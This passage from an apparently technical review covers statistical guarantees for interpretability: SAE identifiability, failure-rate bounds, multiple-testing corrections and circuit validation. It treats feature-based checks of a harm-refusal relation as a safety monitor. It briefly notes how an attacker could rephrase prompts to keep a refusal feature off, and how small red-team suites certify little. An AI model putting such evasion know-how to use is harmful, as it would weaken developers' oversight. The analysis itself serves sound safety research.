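Automated interpretability scores are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature's label is right. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on random networks often got scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead fixed some of the SAE's own weights at random values or kept them close to those values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability,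 against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Whether SAE features are identifiable

If two training runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same data produce different features, at most one set can be the model's own. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data would yield almost the same feature directions and strengths, ignoring order and sign. This requirement is weaker than finding the model's true concepts, but researchers can test it.

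They prove that agreeing on the directions is not enough to determine which features are active. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), ignoring their lengths. The activation (3, 3) equals 3(1, 0) + 3(0, 1), and also 2(1, 0.5) + 2(0.5, 1). Both descriptions are exact and use two features. If (0, 1) is labeled "refusal", then refusal is active in the first description and inactive in the second.

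A second theorem gives conditions under which SAEs are nearly identifiable. Reconstruction error must be low, features that occur together must point in sufficiently different directions, and the data must contain enough combinations of features and strengths. In particular, for any feature A, some pairs of inputs must have only A in common. But if A always implies B, any two inputs with A also share B. The theorem therefore does not apply to an SAE in which a perfect implication holds, which is the case the developer hopes to establish. An earlier theorem, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), has a similar limitation. It shows that SAEs recover the true features uniquely as those features become so rare that almost every input has at most one, whereas if A implied B, every input with A would have at least two.

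After the conference had accepted their paper, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proofs in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra and found that one assumption was too weak, which reviewers had missed. The original version required each combination of active features to occur with sufficiently varied strengths, but the proof needed the strengths to stay varied among the inputs that also activate a given combination in the second SAE. Nelson and colleagues now assume that the strengths are spread over a region with positive volume, with at least some minimum density, so that they still vary enough within a sizeable part of it. The theorem's conclusion did not change. Whether a real model meets the new assumption has to be tested empirically.

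In practice, SAEs are only partly stable. Nelson and colleagues trained standard SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-160M, with different random seeds. After they matched features across runs, the average cosine similarity between directions was 0.81, but only about 40% of the features active on an input in either run were active in both. Allowing negative strengths raised this to 63%. A guarantee about two SAE features therefore applies only to the trained SAE they come from, and the developer must establish it again after retraining.

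Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Some general features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. These gaps went away when they let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, which suggests that too strict a sparsity limit partly caused them.

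Their theory also covers features that imply one another. If a general feature has strength p and direction u, and a specific one has strength c and direction v, then for any number λ:

p·u + c·v = (p + λc)·u + c·(v − λu).

The directions are therefore not unique. When p equals c, setting λ to −1 gives the general feature a strength of zero, which is absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that c can exceed p. The new strength would then sometimes be negative, which an ordinary SAE does not allow. In the four-feature toy experiment, all strengths were equal, so nothing prevented absorption. How often absorption occurs in large SAEs may depend on which assumption is closer to real models.

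Under their assumptions, a sufficiently large and well-trained SAE correctly identifies when common features are active, which is the information an implication requires. But the features' strengths can change. For example, if p, c and λ are all 1, the general feature's strength rises from 1 to 2 and crosses a threshold of 1.5. Orderings and numerical predictions are therefore less reliable than implications that count any positive strength as active.

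The theory guarantees recovery only for the most common features. Korznikov and colleagues found the same bias in synthetic data with 3,200 known features. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. This bias is a serious problem for safety because requests for the most dangerous kinds of help are rare in ordinary text.

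### Prediction without a correct label

An engineer may not care what a feature represents if it predicts something useful. Evidence for this view comes from the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which did about as well as trained ones at detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and at editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to judging explanations by their usefulness, but adds that tests of usefulness also need random baselines and estimates of uncertainty.

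On this view, a proof that one numbered feature implies another still holds for the inputs it covers, because it doesn't depend on the features' labels. A statistical bound on how often the readings violate the relation also still holds for the same SAE, thresholds and input distribution. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bound on prediction error doesn't need labels either.

Of the claims that hold even if a feature's label is wrong, the most useful ones link the feature's reading to something observable, such as "when feature 6510 is on, the model refuses at least 99% of the time". A developer can check refusals by reading the replies, so the only labeling errors are mistakes in grading them. It does not follow that the model refuses harmful requests, because feature 6510 may be off for many of them. Without a correct label to suggest what the feature responds to, there is also less reason to expect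 the correlation to continue on new kinds of prompts.

A developer who needs a claim about harm can use a probe trained on labelled prompts instead of an SAE feature. In the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues, no SAE performed as well as the probes. The developer can then use fresh labelled prompts to measure how often the probe misses harmful requests, and put that rate directly into the inequality.

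## Bounds on how often a relation fails

All three rates in the inequality between readings and concepts have to be estimated from samples. Each is the probability of one kind of error on a random input, so the same bounds apply to all three. The violation rate v is the example here.

### No violations in n trials

Suppose the developer draws n prompts independently and none of them violates the relation. Each prompt had a probability of 1 − v of passing, so the probability of this clean record was (1 − v)^n. The higher the violation rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. At confidence 1−δ, the developer can rule out every rate that would produce a clean record with a probability below δ. Setting (1 − v)^n equal to δ and solving for v gives the zero-failure bound:

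v ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula, ln(1/δ)/n, to AI systems that control simulated robots. There, about 45 episodes without a failure show, at 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%.

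Solving for n instead gives the number of clean trials that each tolerance requires.

| Tolerance ε | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

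Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 1.5 times as many trials, while lowering the tolerated failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared such numbers with the size of public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520. If a model passes all of them, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is at most 0.57%, with 95% confidence. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing them all, and one with a rate of 0.01% would have a 95% chance. The largest of the eight test suites in the comparison had 2,100 prompts, too few to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

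A clean record is also weak evidence for choosing between two similar violation rates. For example, 3,000 clean trials are about 4.5 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so they would shift even odds between these rates to about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the lower one. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds by a factor of 100 would take 9,204 clean trials.

### Records that contain violations

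If k of the n trials violate the relation, the Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning. It is the largest v for which a record with k or fewer violations still has a probability of at least δ:

Σ (n choose i) × v^i × (1 − v)^(n−i) ≥ δ, summing from i = 0 to k.

With 3,000 trials and 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.10% after no violations, 0.16% after one, 0.26% after three and 0.56% after ten. A single violation therefore only raises the statistical bound, whereas it would invalidate a proof that the relation always holds. To show a rate of at most 0.1% after one violation, the developer needs 4,742 trials, compared with 2,995 after none.

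However, the developer can't decide to extend the sample after seeing the violation. Suppose the plan is to run 2,995 trials, accept the model if there are no violations, and, if there is exactly one, extend the sample to 4,742 and accept the model if there are no more. A model with a true rate just above 0.1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time, not 5%, so this plan needs a bound that allows for repeated checks.

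*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends the Clopper–Pearson bound over the common practice of reporting an average plus or minus two standard errors. That practice fails badly when errors are rare, because a sample with no errors gives an estimated standard error of zero. The interval then implies that the true error rate is exactly zero, however small the sample.

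Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that is valid but often much looser:

v ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

After 3,000 trials without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.2%, 22 times the zero-failure bound of 0.1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure. The inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1, so it allows for results that vary as much as coin flips, but when violations are rare, nearly all results are the same. The two methods differ much less when errors are common. In Langford's example, a weather forecast is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, the Hoeffding-type interval for its true error rate is 26–50%, and the exact interval is 30–47%.

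Hoeffding's bound is useful for averages of quantities that can take more than two values, such as a model's prediction loss, but there is no good reason to use it for violation counts.

### Collecting trials for the running example

Only one prompt in 10,000 activates the harmful-request feature and so tests the implication. Collecting 3,000 such prompts takes about 30 million prompts in total, which a service that receives a million a day would supply in a month. To show a conditional violation rate of at most one in a million, the developer would need 30 billion prompts, or about 82 years of traffic.

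Testing a relation between internal features costs less per trial than testing behaviour. Reading both features takes one pass of the prompt through the model, up to the layer in question, and the developer doesn't have to generate a reply or pay someone to grade it. The developer may therefore be able to afford 30 million trials even where 30 million graded conversations would be too expensive.

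The count of trials can also be misleading. Suppose the 3,000 relevant prompts are really 300 requests with ten paraphrases each. A standard correction, which Kaur describes, divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of paraphrases per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 1,579 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the equivalent number is 545. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a model of the dependence itself for the final bound. But a record without violations contains no information about ρ, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count the 300 requests as the trials, which limits the share of requests with any violation among their ten paraphrases to about 1%.

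*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) tested whether restrictions would cause solutions by coding agents to be rejected, and found no rejections. It reports two upper bounds from this result. If the solutions are independent, the rejection rate is at most 4.95%. If only the 25 underlying tasks are independent, the bound is more than twice as high, with at most 11.29% of tasks having a rejection.

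When several replies are sampled for each prompt, the failure rate per prompt can differ from the rate per reply, which matters more to users. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts after sampling five replies to each. This supports an interval of 0.33–3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful reply, but the rate per reply can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies. In the running example, extra replies would add no trials because both readings are taken before the reply begins.

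Finally, the bound applies to a single prompt, but users can try again. With a violation rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent attempts is 63%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated attempts at multi-step tasks. Suppose a task has four steps and an AI agent has failed ten test attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support that claim for only ten attempts. Both results assume that no step becomes easier in use than it was in the test, whatever the agent has learned from earlier failures. An attacker who learns which phrasings keep the refusal feature off would break the equivalent assumption for the violation bound.

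### Choosing a relation after looking at the data

All these bounds assume that the developer chose the relation before seeing the data. But researchers often search a large dictionary of features for pairs that seem related, and some pairs will fit the data perfectly by chance.

Suppose that 1,600 rare features are each active on three inputs in a dataset, and that 100 common features are each active on 10% of inputs. If none of them are related, the probability that a particular common feature is active on all three inputs of a particular rare one is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. There are 160,000 such pairs, so the search will find about 160 implications that have no violations but hold only by chance.

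Probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds deal with this by covering every relation that the developer could have chosen. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1−δ, and "approximately" to the tolerance ε. For a finite list of M candidates, the method is to allow each one a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that at least one of the M bounds is wrong is then at most M × δ/M = δ, even if the candidates are related to each other. For relations with no violations in n relevant trials, the bound becomes

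v ≤ ln(M/δ)/n.

*Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the corresponding version of Hoeffding's bound, in which the penalty for considering M candidates grows only with the logarithm of M.

Searching all the possible implications between features in an SAE requires surprisingly few additional trials. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses SAEs with about 16,000 features for each layer of Gemma-2-2B. With 16,384 features, there are about 268 million ordered pairs, and each is a possible implication. Searching all of them raises the logarithm in the bound from 3.0 to 22.4, so the developer needs about 22,400 relevant trials, instead of 3,000, to show a violation rate of at most 0.1%.

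Finding those trials is harder. In the SAEs of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, about 100 features are active on each token. An average feature is active on one token in 164, so 22,400 trials take about 3.7 million tokens. Many features are much rarer. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, treats it as normal for around 10% of features not to activate once in 100,000 tokens. For a feature that is active on one token in a million, 3,000 trials take 3 billion tokens, before any correction for searching. This rarity multiplies the data requirement by a million, far more than the factor of 7.5 from the correction.

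Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal recorded which features were among the 64 strongest at each position in 2.24 million tokens of web text, using an SAE with 131,072 features. Nearly 14% of the features appeared fewer than 50 times. Even with 50 independent appearances and no violations, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.8% for a relation chosen in advance and 41% for one found by searching all pairs in that SAE.

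#### Testing on fresh data

A developer can avoid most of the correction by splitting the data, searching one part and testing the chosen relation on the other. This gives a held-out bound, which needs only the original ln(1/δ) term because the relation was fixed before the test data were used. Langford compares the procedure to a game in which a learner must commit to a rule before a verifier draws the test examples. A uniform bound, such as the one above, covers all the candidates at once, so it remains valid on the data used for the search.

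The held-out bound is usually better. In the example with 50 appearances, keeping 25 for the test gives a bound of 11% if there are no violations, compared with 41% for the uniform bound on all 50. The uniform bound is mainly useful when the developer has already used all the data or wants to make claims about every pair at once.

Testing a short list also requires only a small correction. If the search produces 20 promising relations, dividing δ by 20 raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 6.0. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use this correction to choose instructions for a language model that blocks malicious requests. They generate a fixed list of instructions from training data, then use separate examples to bound each instruction's rate of missed attacks.

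Jawad and colleagues' second method generates new instructions based on the results of earlier tests. The simple correction no longer works, because the later instructions depend on the test data. They therefore limit the information the search receives about each result, and stop the search when a fixed allowance runs out. The same problem arises if a developer finds a violation, raises the threshold for the harm feature to remove it, and tests the new relation on the same prompts.

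A developer who has a favourite relation but also wants to search can divide δ unequally. Langford calls the resulting bound Occam's razor. For example, giving half of δ to "harm implies refusal" raises the logarithm in its bound only from 3.0 to 3.7, and dividing the other half among the remaining pairs raises theirs from 22.4 to 23.1. The developer must fix these shares before seeing the data.

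Thresholds and probe directions can take infinitely many values, so M would be infinite. But on a finite dataset, many of those values give the same results. For example, moving one threshold past n inputs gives at most n + 1 different sets of active inputs. More advanced PAC bounds use such counts in place of M, which makes them somewhat looser.

#### Controlling the share of false discoveries

A researcher who is only exploring may accept some false relations. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls this rate in a search for SAE features associated with the sentiment of film reviews. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that has similar correlations to the other features but no link of its own to sentiment. It then selects the features that predict sentiment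 better than their copies by a sufficient margin. With a target rate of 10%, it selected 129 of the 512 features tested.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which is doubtful for SAE features because their strengths are usually exactly zero. Even if the 10% target holds, it applies to the list on average and doesn't bound how often any one relation fails. A developer who wants to rely on a relation still has to test it on fresh data.

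### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal apply PAC-style bounds to a different question, whether an SAE keeps enough information to predict text as the original model does. They replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, leave the later layers unchanged, and call the modified model the SAE proxy.

They first run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens and collect every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest. This collection is the feature pool. They then draw N fresh sequences of 32 tokens each and measure three quantities:

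- L, the average loss of the SAE proxy when it may use only features from the pool;
- g, the average difference in loss between the original model and the unrestricted SAE proxy, ignoring its sign;
- q, the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool.

The loss is measured in bits of surprise per token, so lower is better. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix each model's predictions half and half with uniform guessing to keep the loss within a fixed range of width Δ. For Llama-3-8B, Δ is about 17 bits.

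The theorem follows from two observations. Replacing the activation can change the average loss by at most the true value of g. Restricting the SAE to the pool makes a difference only when a feature is missing, and then by at most Δ. With an allowance for sampling error in each of the three measurements, the original model's true average loss is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

L + g + Δq + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/(2N)) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/(2N)).

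For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, with 10,000 sequences and 95% confidence, the first three terms are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049 bits. The sampling allowances add 0.748, for a total of about 7.92 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also calculate a uniform version of the bound, which holds for every possible pool of the same size. They include it as a stress test and acknowledge that ordinary held-out testing doesn't require it, because they fixed the pool on separate data. The logarithm of the number of possible pools is 2,549 for Llama at layer 30, compared with 19.4 for all ordered pairs of 16,384 features, so the uniform bound is far looser. The next table gives the results at the first sample size where this bound fell below the loss from uniform guessing.

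| Model | Sequences N | Uniform guessing | SAE bound for all pools | SAE bound for the chosen pool | Direct bound on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 15.62 bits | 13.96 bits | 9.18 bits | 7.62 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 17.97 bits | 16.91 bits | 8.34 bits | 6.34 bits |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 16.97 bits | 16.46 bits | 8.24 bits | 5.59 bits |

Because they found these sample sizes by checking the bound repeatedly, the crossing points themselves don't carry 95% confidence.

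Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound non-vacuous if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary, which is a weak standard for a language model. For Llama, the uniform bound of 16.46 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 90,000 equally likely tokens, compared with 128,000 in the whole vocabulary. The bound for the chosen pool is much more informative, equivalent to guessing among about 300 tokens.

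The direct bound comes from testing the original model on the same sequences and applying Hoeffding's inequality. It is tighter than the SAE bound in every case, but it does not depend on the SAE, so only the SAE bound also tests the reconstruction.

#### Layers that more data cannot certify

As N grows, the sampling allowances shrink towards zero, but the three measured terms do not. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B, those terms add up to 26.3, 25.2, 19.3 and 17.05 bits, all above the 16.97 bits for uniform guessing. If the measurements are accurate, no number of sequences can bring the bound below 16.97 bits at those layers. At layers 20, 24, 28 and 30, the totals are 12.5, 10.7, 10.5 and 7.2 bits, and the uniform bound fell below 16.97 bits after 450,000, 150,000, 90,000 and 10,000 sequences respectively. The SAE proxy agreed with the original model's most likely next token less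 than 1% of the time at layer 4 and 67% at layer 30.

An SAE can be useful even when its bound is vacuous. At layer 16, the proxy's loss was 10.7 bits, far better than guessing. The bound is vacuous because it counts the damage from reconstruction twice, once in the proxy's loss and again in the gap g. Using 64 features may also have worsened the Llama results, since the SAEs for that model normally use 192. At layer 30, the uniform bound with 128 features became non-vacuous after about 1,000 sequences, while with 16 features it took about 774,000.

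A bound on g alone is a more direct way to measure how much the SAE changes the model's predictions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the layer 30 measurements gives an average change of at most about 1.12 bits per token, at 95% confidence. This bound avoids counting the damage twice and comparing the model with a guesser that nobody would use.

Neither bound would show whether the SAE preserves the relation between harm and refusal. If harmful prompts made up one in 10,000 inputs and the SAE ruined the model's predictions on all of them, the average loss would change by at most 17/10,000, or 0.0017 bits, far less than the sampling allowance.

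## Causal relations tested by intervening on the model

An implication from the harm feature to the refusal feature can have a low violation rate even if the harm feature does not cause the refusal feature to activate. For example, the word "bomb" might activate both features through separate parts of the model. The implication would then hold on every prompt containing the word, but deleting the harm feature would leave refusal unchanged. The implication could fail if an attacker wrote "device" instead, because this might turn off the refusal feature while other cues kept the harm feature active.

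Telling these cases apart requires intervening on the model. The running example needs an adjustment first because it reads both features from the same activation, where neither can affect the other because the model has already computed both. The two directions, (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), also overlap. The projection of one onto the other is 0.64, so adding one unit of the harm direction raises the refusal reading by 0.64 even if harm has no causal effect on refusal. A causal test should change harm at one layer and read refusal at a later one. It should also remove the overlap, because each transformer layer adds its output to the activation it receives and so carries the 0.64 increase forward to later layers.

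### Patching and interchange interventions

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. For example, the model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

1. In the clean run, the model processes this prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
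2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a version without the relevant information, for example with different names.
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts again, but the researcher replaces a chosen component's activation with the one from the other prompt.

Copying a component's clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying its corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, but this test can miss a real cause because other components sometimes compensate for the change.

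Asiaee measures the share of the behaviour that a patch restores:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

The score is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". For example, if the score were 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run, the patch would restore 3.6 of the 4 points lost, a recovery of 0.9. Asiaee limits recovery to between 0 and 1, so a patch that raises the score above the clean run's counts as full recovery.

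An interchange intervention tests an explanation of what the model computes. The explanation consists of a few named variables, and the researcher states where the model stores each one. The researcher then copies a variable's stored value from the model's run on one input into its run on another, makes the same swap in the explanation, and compares the model's output with the explanation's. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

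A wrong explanation can still achieve fairly high accuracy. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens. They tested the claim that a certain site in layer 7 stores the final answer, and got an accuracy of about 78%. The failures followed a pattern. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so a site that stores only C looks as if it stores the answer.

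If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, we can calculate the accuracy the explanation would get at a site that stores only C. When the copied value of C is true, the output is true, as the explanation predicts. When the copied value is false, the output depends on "A and B" in the receiving input, while the prediction depends on "A and B" in the input the value was copied from. These agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The overall accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%, close to the measured value. On test inputs where "A and B" was always false, the same wrong explanation would score 100%.

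### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), estimates the average of a score over the stated distributions of inputs and interventions:

θ = average of Y(x, i), with input x drawn from D and intervention i drawn from Π.

Y can be any score between 0 and 1, such as recovery, or it can be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. In the second case, θ is the fidelity of the explanation.

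A confidence sequence remains valid when the researcher keeps checking the results, unlike an ordinary confidence interval. It gives an interval after every run, and with probability at least 1−δ, all of these intervals contain θ. The researcher can therefore stop at any time and for any reason.

The simplest version applies Hoeffding's bound at every run and allows run n an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), so that the total over all runs is δ. At 95% confidence, this widens the interval after 1,000 runs from ±0.043 to ±0.095.

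A betting construction is much tighter when the results vary little. To test a candidate value m for θ, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and chooses each bet λ before seeing the next result. After n results, the gambler has

K(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)).

If θ equals m, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence excludes every m for which the money has reached 1/δ.

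Suppose an explanation matches the model in every run, and the researcher wants to rule out a fidelity of 0.9. With a bet of 0.5, the largest Asiaee allows, each match multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. The money passes 20, the threshold for 95% confidence, after 62 matches. When Asiaee compared a network with an identical copy, certifying 90% fidelity took 64 runs rather than 62, because the bets start at zero and grow. The Hoeffding version took 889 runs. The zero-failure bound would need only 29, but the researcher would have to fix that number beforehand.

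Asiaee also measured how often the intervals contain the true value. In each of 500 repeated experiments, the program checked the interval after every ten runs and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% of experiments at a nominal confidence of 90%, in 96.6% at 95% and in 99.2% at 99%.

#### Searching for failures

A researcher who finds a failure may want to test more interventions like it, but failures would then count too heavily in a plain average. CIF corrects this by giving each result an importance weight, which is the probability of its intervention under Π divided by that intervention's probability under the sampling actually used.

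Suppose a suspicious kind of intervention makes up 1% of Π. If 70% of draws come from Π and the other 30% target the suspicious kind, that kind makes up 30.7% of the tests. Each of its results then has a weight of 1/30.7, or about 0.03, and every other result has a weight of about 1.43. Very large weights would widen the interval, and drawing a fixed share of the tests from Π prevents them.

In five matched repeats, sampling guided by past failures did not save runs compared with random sampling. Random sampling took a median of 88 runs to show that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 70%, and guided sampling took 118. Random sampling took 1,217 runs to show that a borderline explanation had a fidelity of at least 90%, and guided sampling took 3,800.

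### One explanation, two swap probabilities

Asiaee's main experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. The explanations were smaller networks that kept only some of these units. For each run, Asiaee drew two images and, with probability p for each retained unit, replaced its value for one image with its value for the other. Asiaee made the same replacements in both networks and counted the run as a match if they predicted the same digit. The table shows three explanations that each kept 256 units.

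| How the explanation was made | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Runs to certify 90%, betting | Runs to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 64 | 1,141 | 68.9% |
| Merge units | 98.4% | 93 | 1,219 | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 249 | 3,549 | 52.1% |

Matching in all 64 runs partly reflects luck, since an explanation with 99% fidelity has only about an even chance of doing so. At p = 0.5, none of the 12 explanations tested could be certified at 90%, and no number of runs would change that if the estimates are accurate.

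Whether keeping the most variable units gives a good explanation therefore depends on p, and neither value is obviously right. At 0.1, a run changes only about 26 of the 256 units, so both networks may keep predicting the original digit. Even a random half of the units passed, which suggests that the test is too easy to provide much evidence about mechanism. At 0.5, half the values come from each image, and perhaps no real image would produce such a mixture, so disagreement between the networks may not matter in practice.

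The choice of score also matters more at a swap probability of 0.5 than at 0.2 or below, where the scores gave similar results. In one comparison at 0.5, Asiaee measured 67% fidelity by counting matching predictions and 58% by comparing predicted probabilities, and the two intervals did not overlap.

Asiaee also applied CIF to the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered 96–97% of the clean behaviour on average. For the 13-head circuit, the betting version certified 90% recovery after 102 runs and 95% after 357. The Hoeffding version needed 1,875 runs for 90% and could not certify 95% within the limit of 2,000. A three-head circuit reached 90% in 110 runs. Since the number of heads made so little difference, high recovery doesn't show that a circuit is complete or that all its parts are necessary.

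### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these properties into three strict tests:

- equivalence, which requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often;
- independence, which requires that, without the circuit, the rest of the model's performance is unrelated to the full model's;
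- minimality, which requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections added at random.

Two circuits that engineers had built into models passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the tests for independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. Two well-known circuits in GPT-2 small, one for the Mary and John task and one for choosing a year later than a given one, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit and half of those from the year circuit with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

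Both circuits still matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. However, passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test found no difference, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real difference.

The results also depended on the replacement values. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing activations throughout the model with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing them only in the circuit. This odd result disappeared when Shi and colleagues set the activations to zero instead.

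### How much circuits vary

A circuit is an estimate, because an algorithm selects it using a sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With a common approximation that uses gradients to save time, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

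They then repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits shared an average of 56% of the connections that appeared in either circuit. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an overlap of 80%.

Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings produced circuits for the year task with 28 and 10 connections, and the circuits shared only three. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was preferable by error rate.

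*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variation. Wu and colleagues reduced the variation between samples of prompts by using a better formula for scoring connections. Variation between individual prompts is often an artefact of the usual error measure, which divides the circuit's effect by the model's. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the ratio is 21, when a perfect match would give 1, even though the effects differ by only 0.2.

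Variation between phrasings was harder to remove. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

Circuits that look different may do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, using a copying task with words of different frequencies. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits typically shared less than 40% of their connections. But when the researchers swapped activations between prompts with words of different frequencies, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time in every model except the smallest. Connections found in at least three of the five test conditions were enough to achieve almost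 all of the circuits' accuracy.

This weakens the inference from different circuits to different algorithms but does not refute Wu and colleagues, because Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the template. Wu and colleagues also report a case in which patching a circuit found on one prompt pushed the verb in another prompt in the wrong direction. Systematically swapping activations between templates would be a better test than comparing lists of connections.

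Makou and colleagues found another problem with how researchers score circuits. Many studies preserve every outgoing connection of a selected component, including ones that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this practice raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

### Circuits that survive edits to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability by voting. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability d, searches for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if a statistical test shows that more than a share τ of such searches would select it. The method rejects a component if the test shows that more than a share τ would leave it out. Otherwise it makes no decision, and the component is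 also excluded from the circuit.

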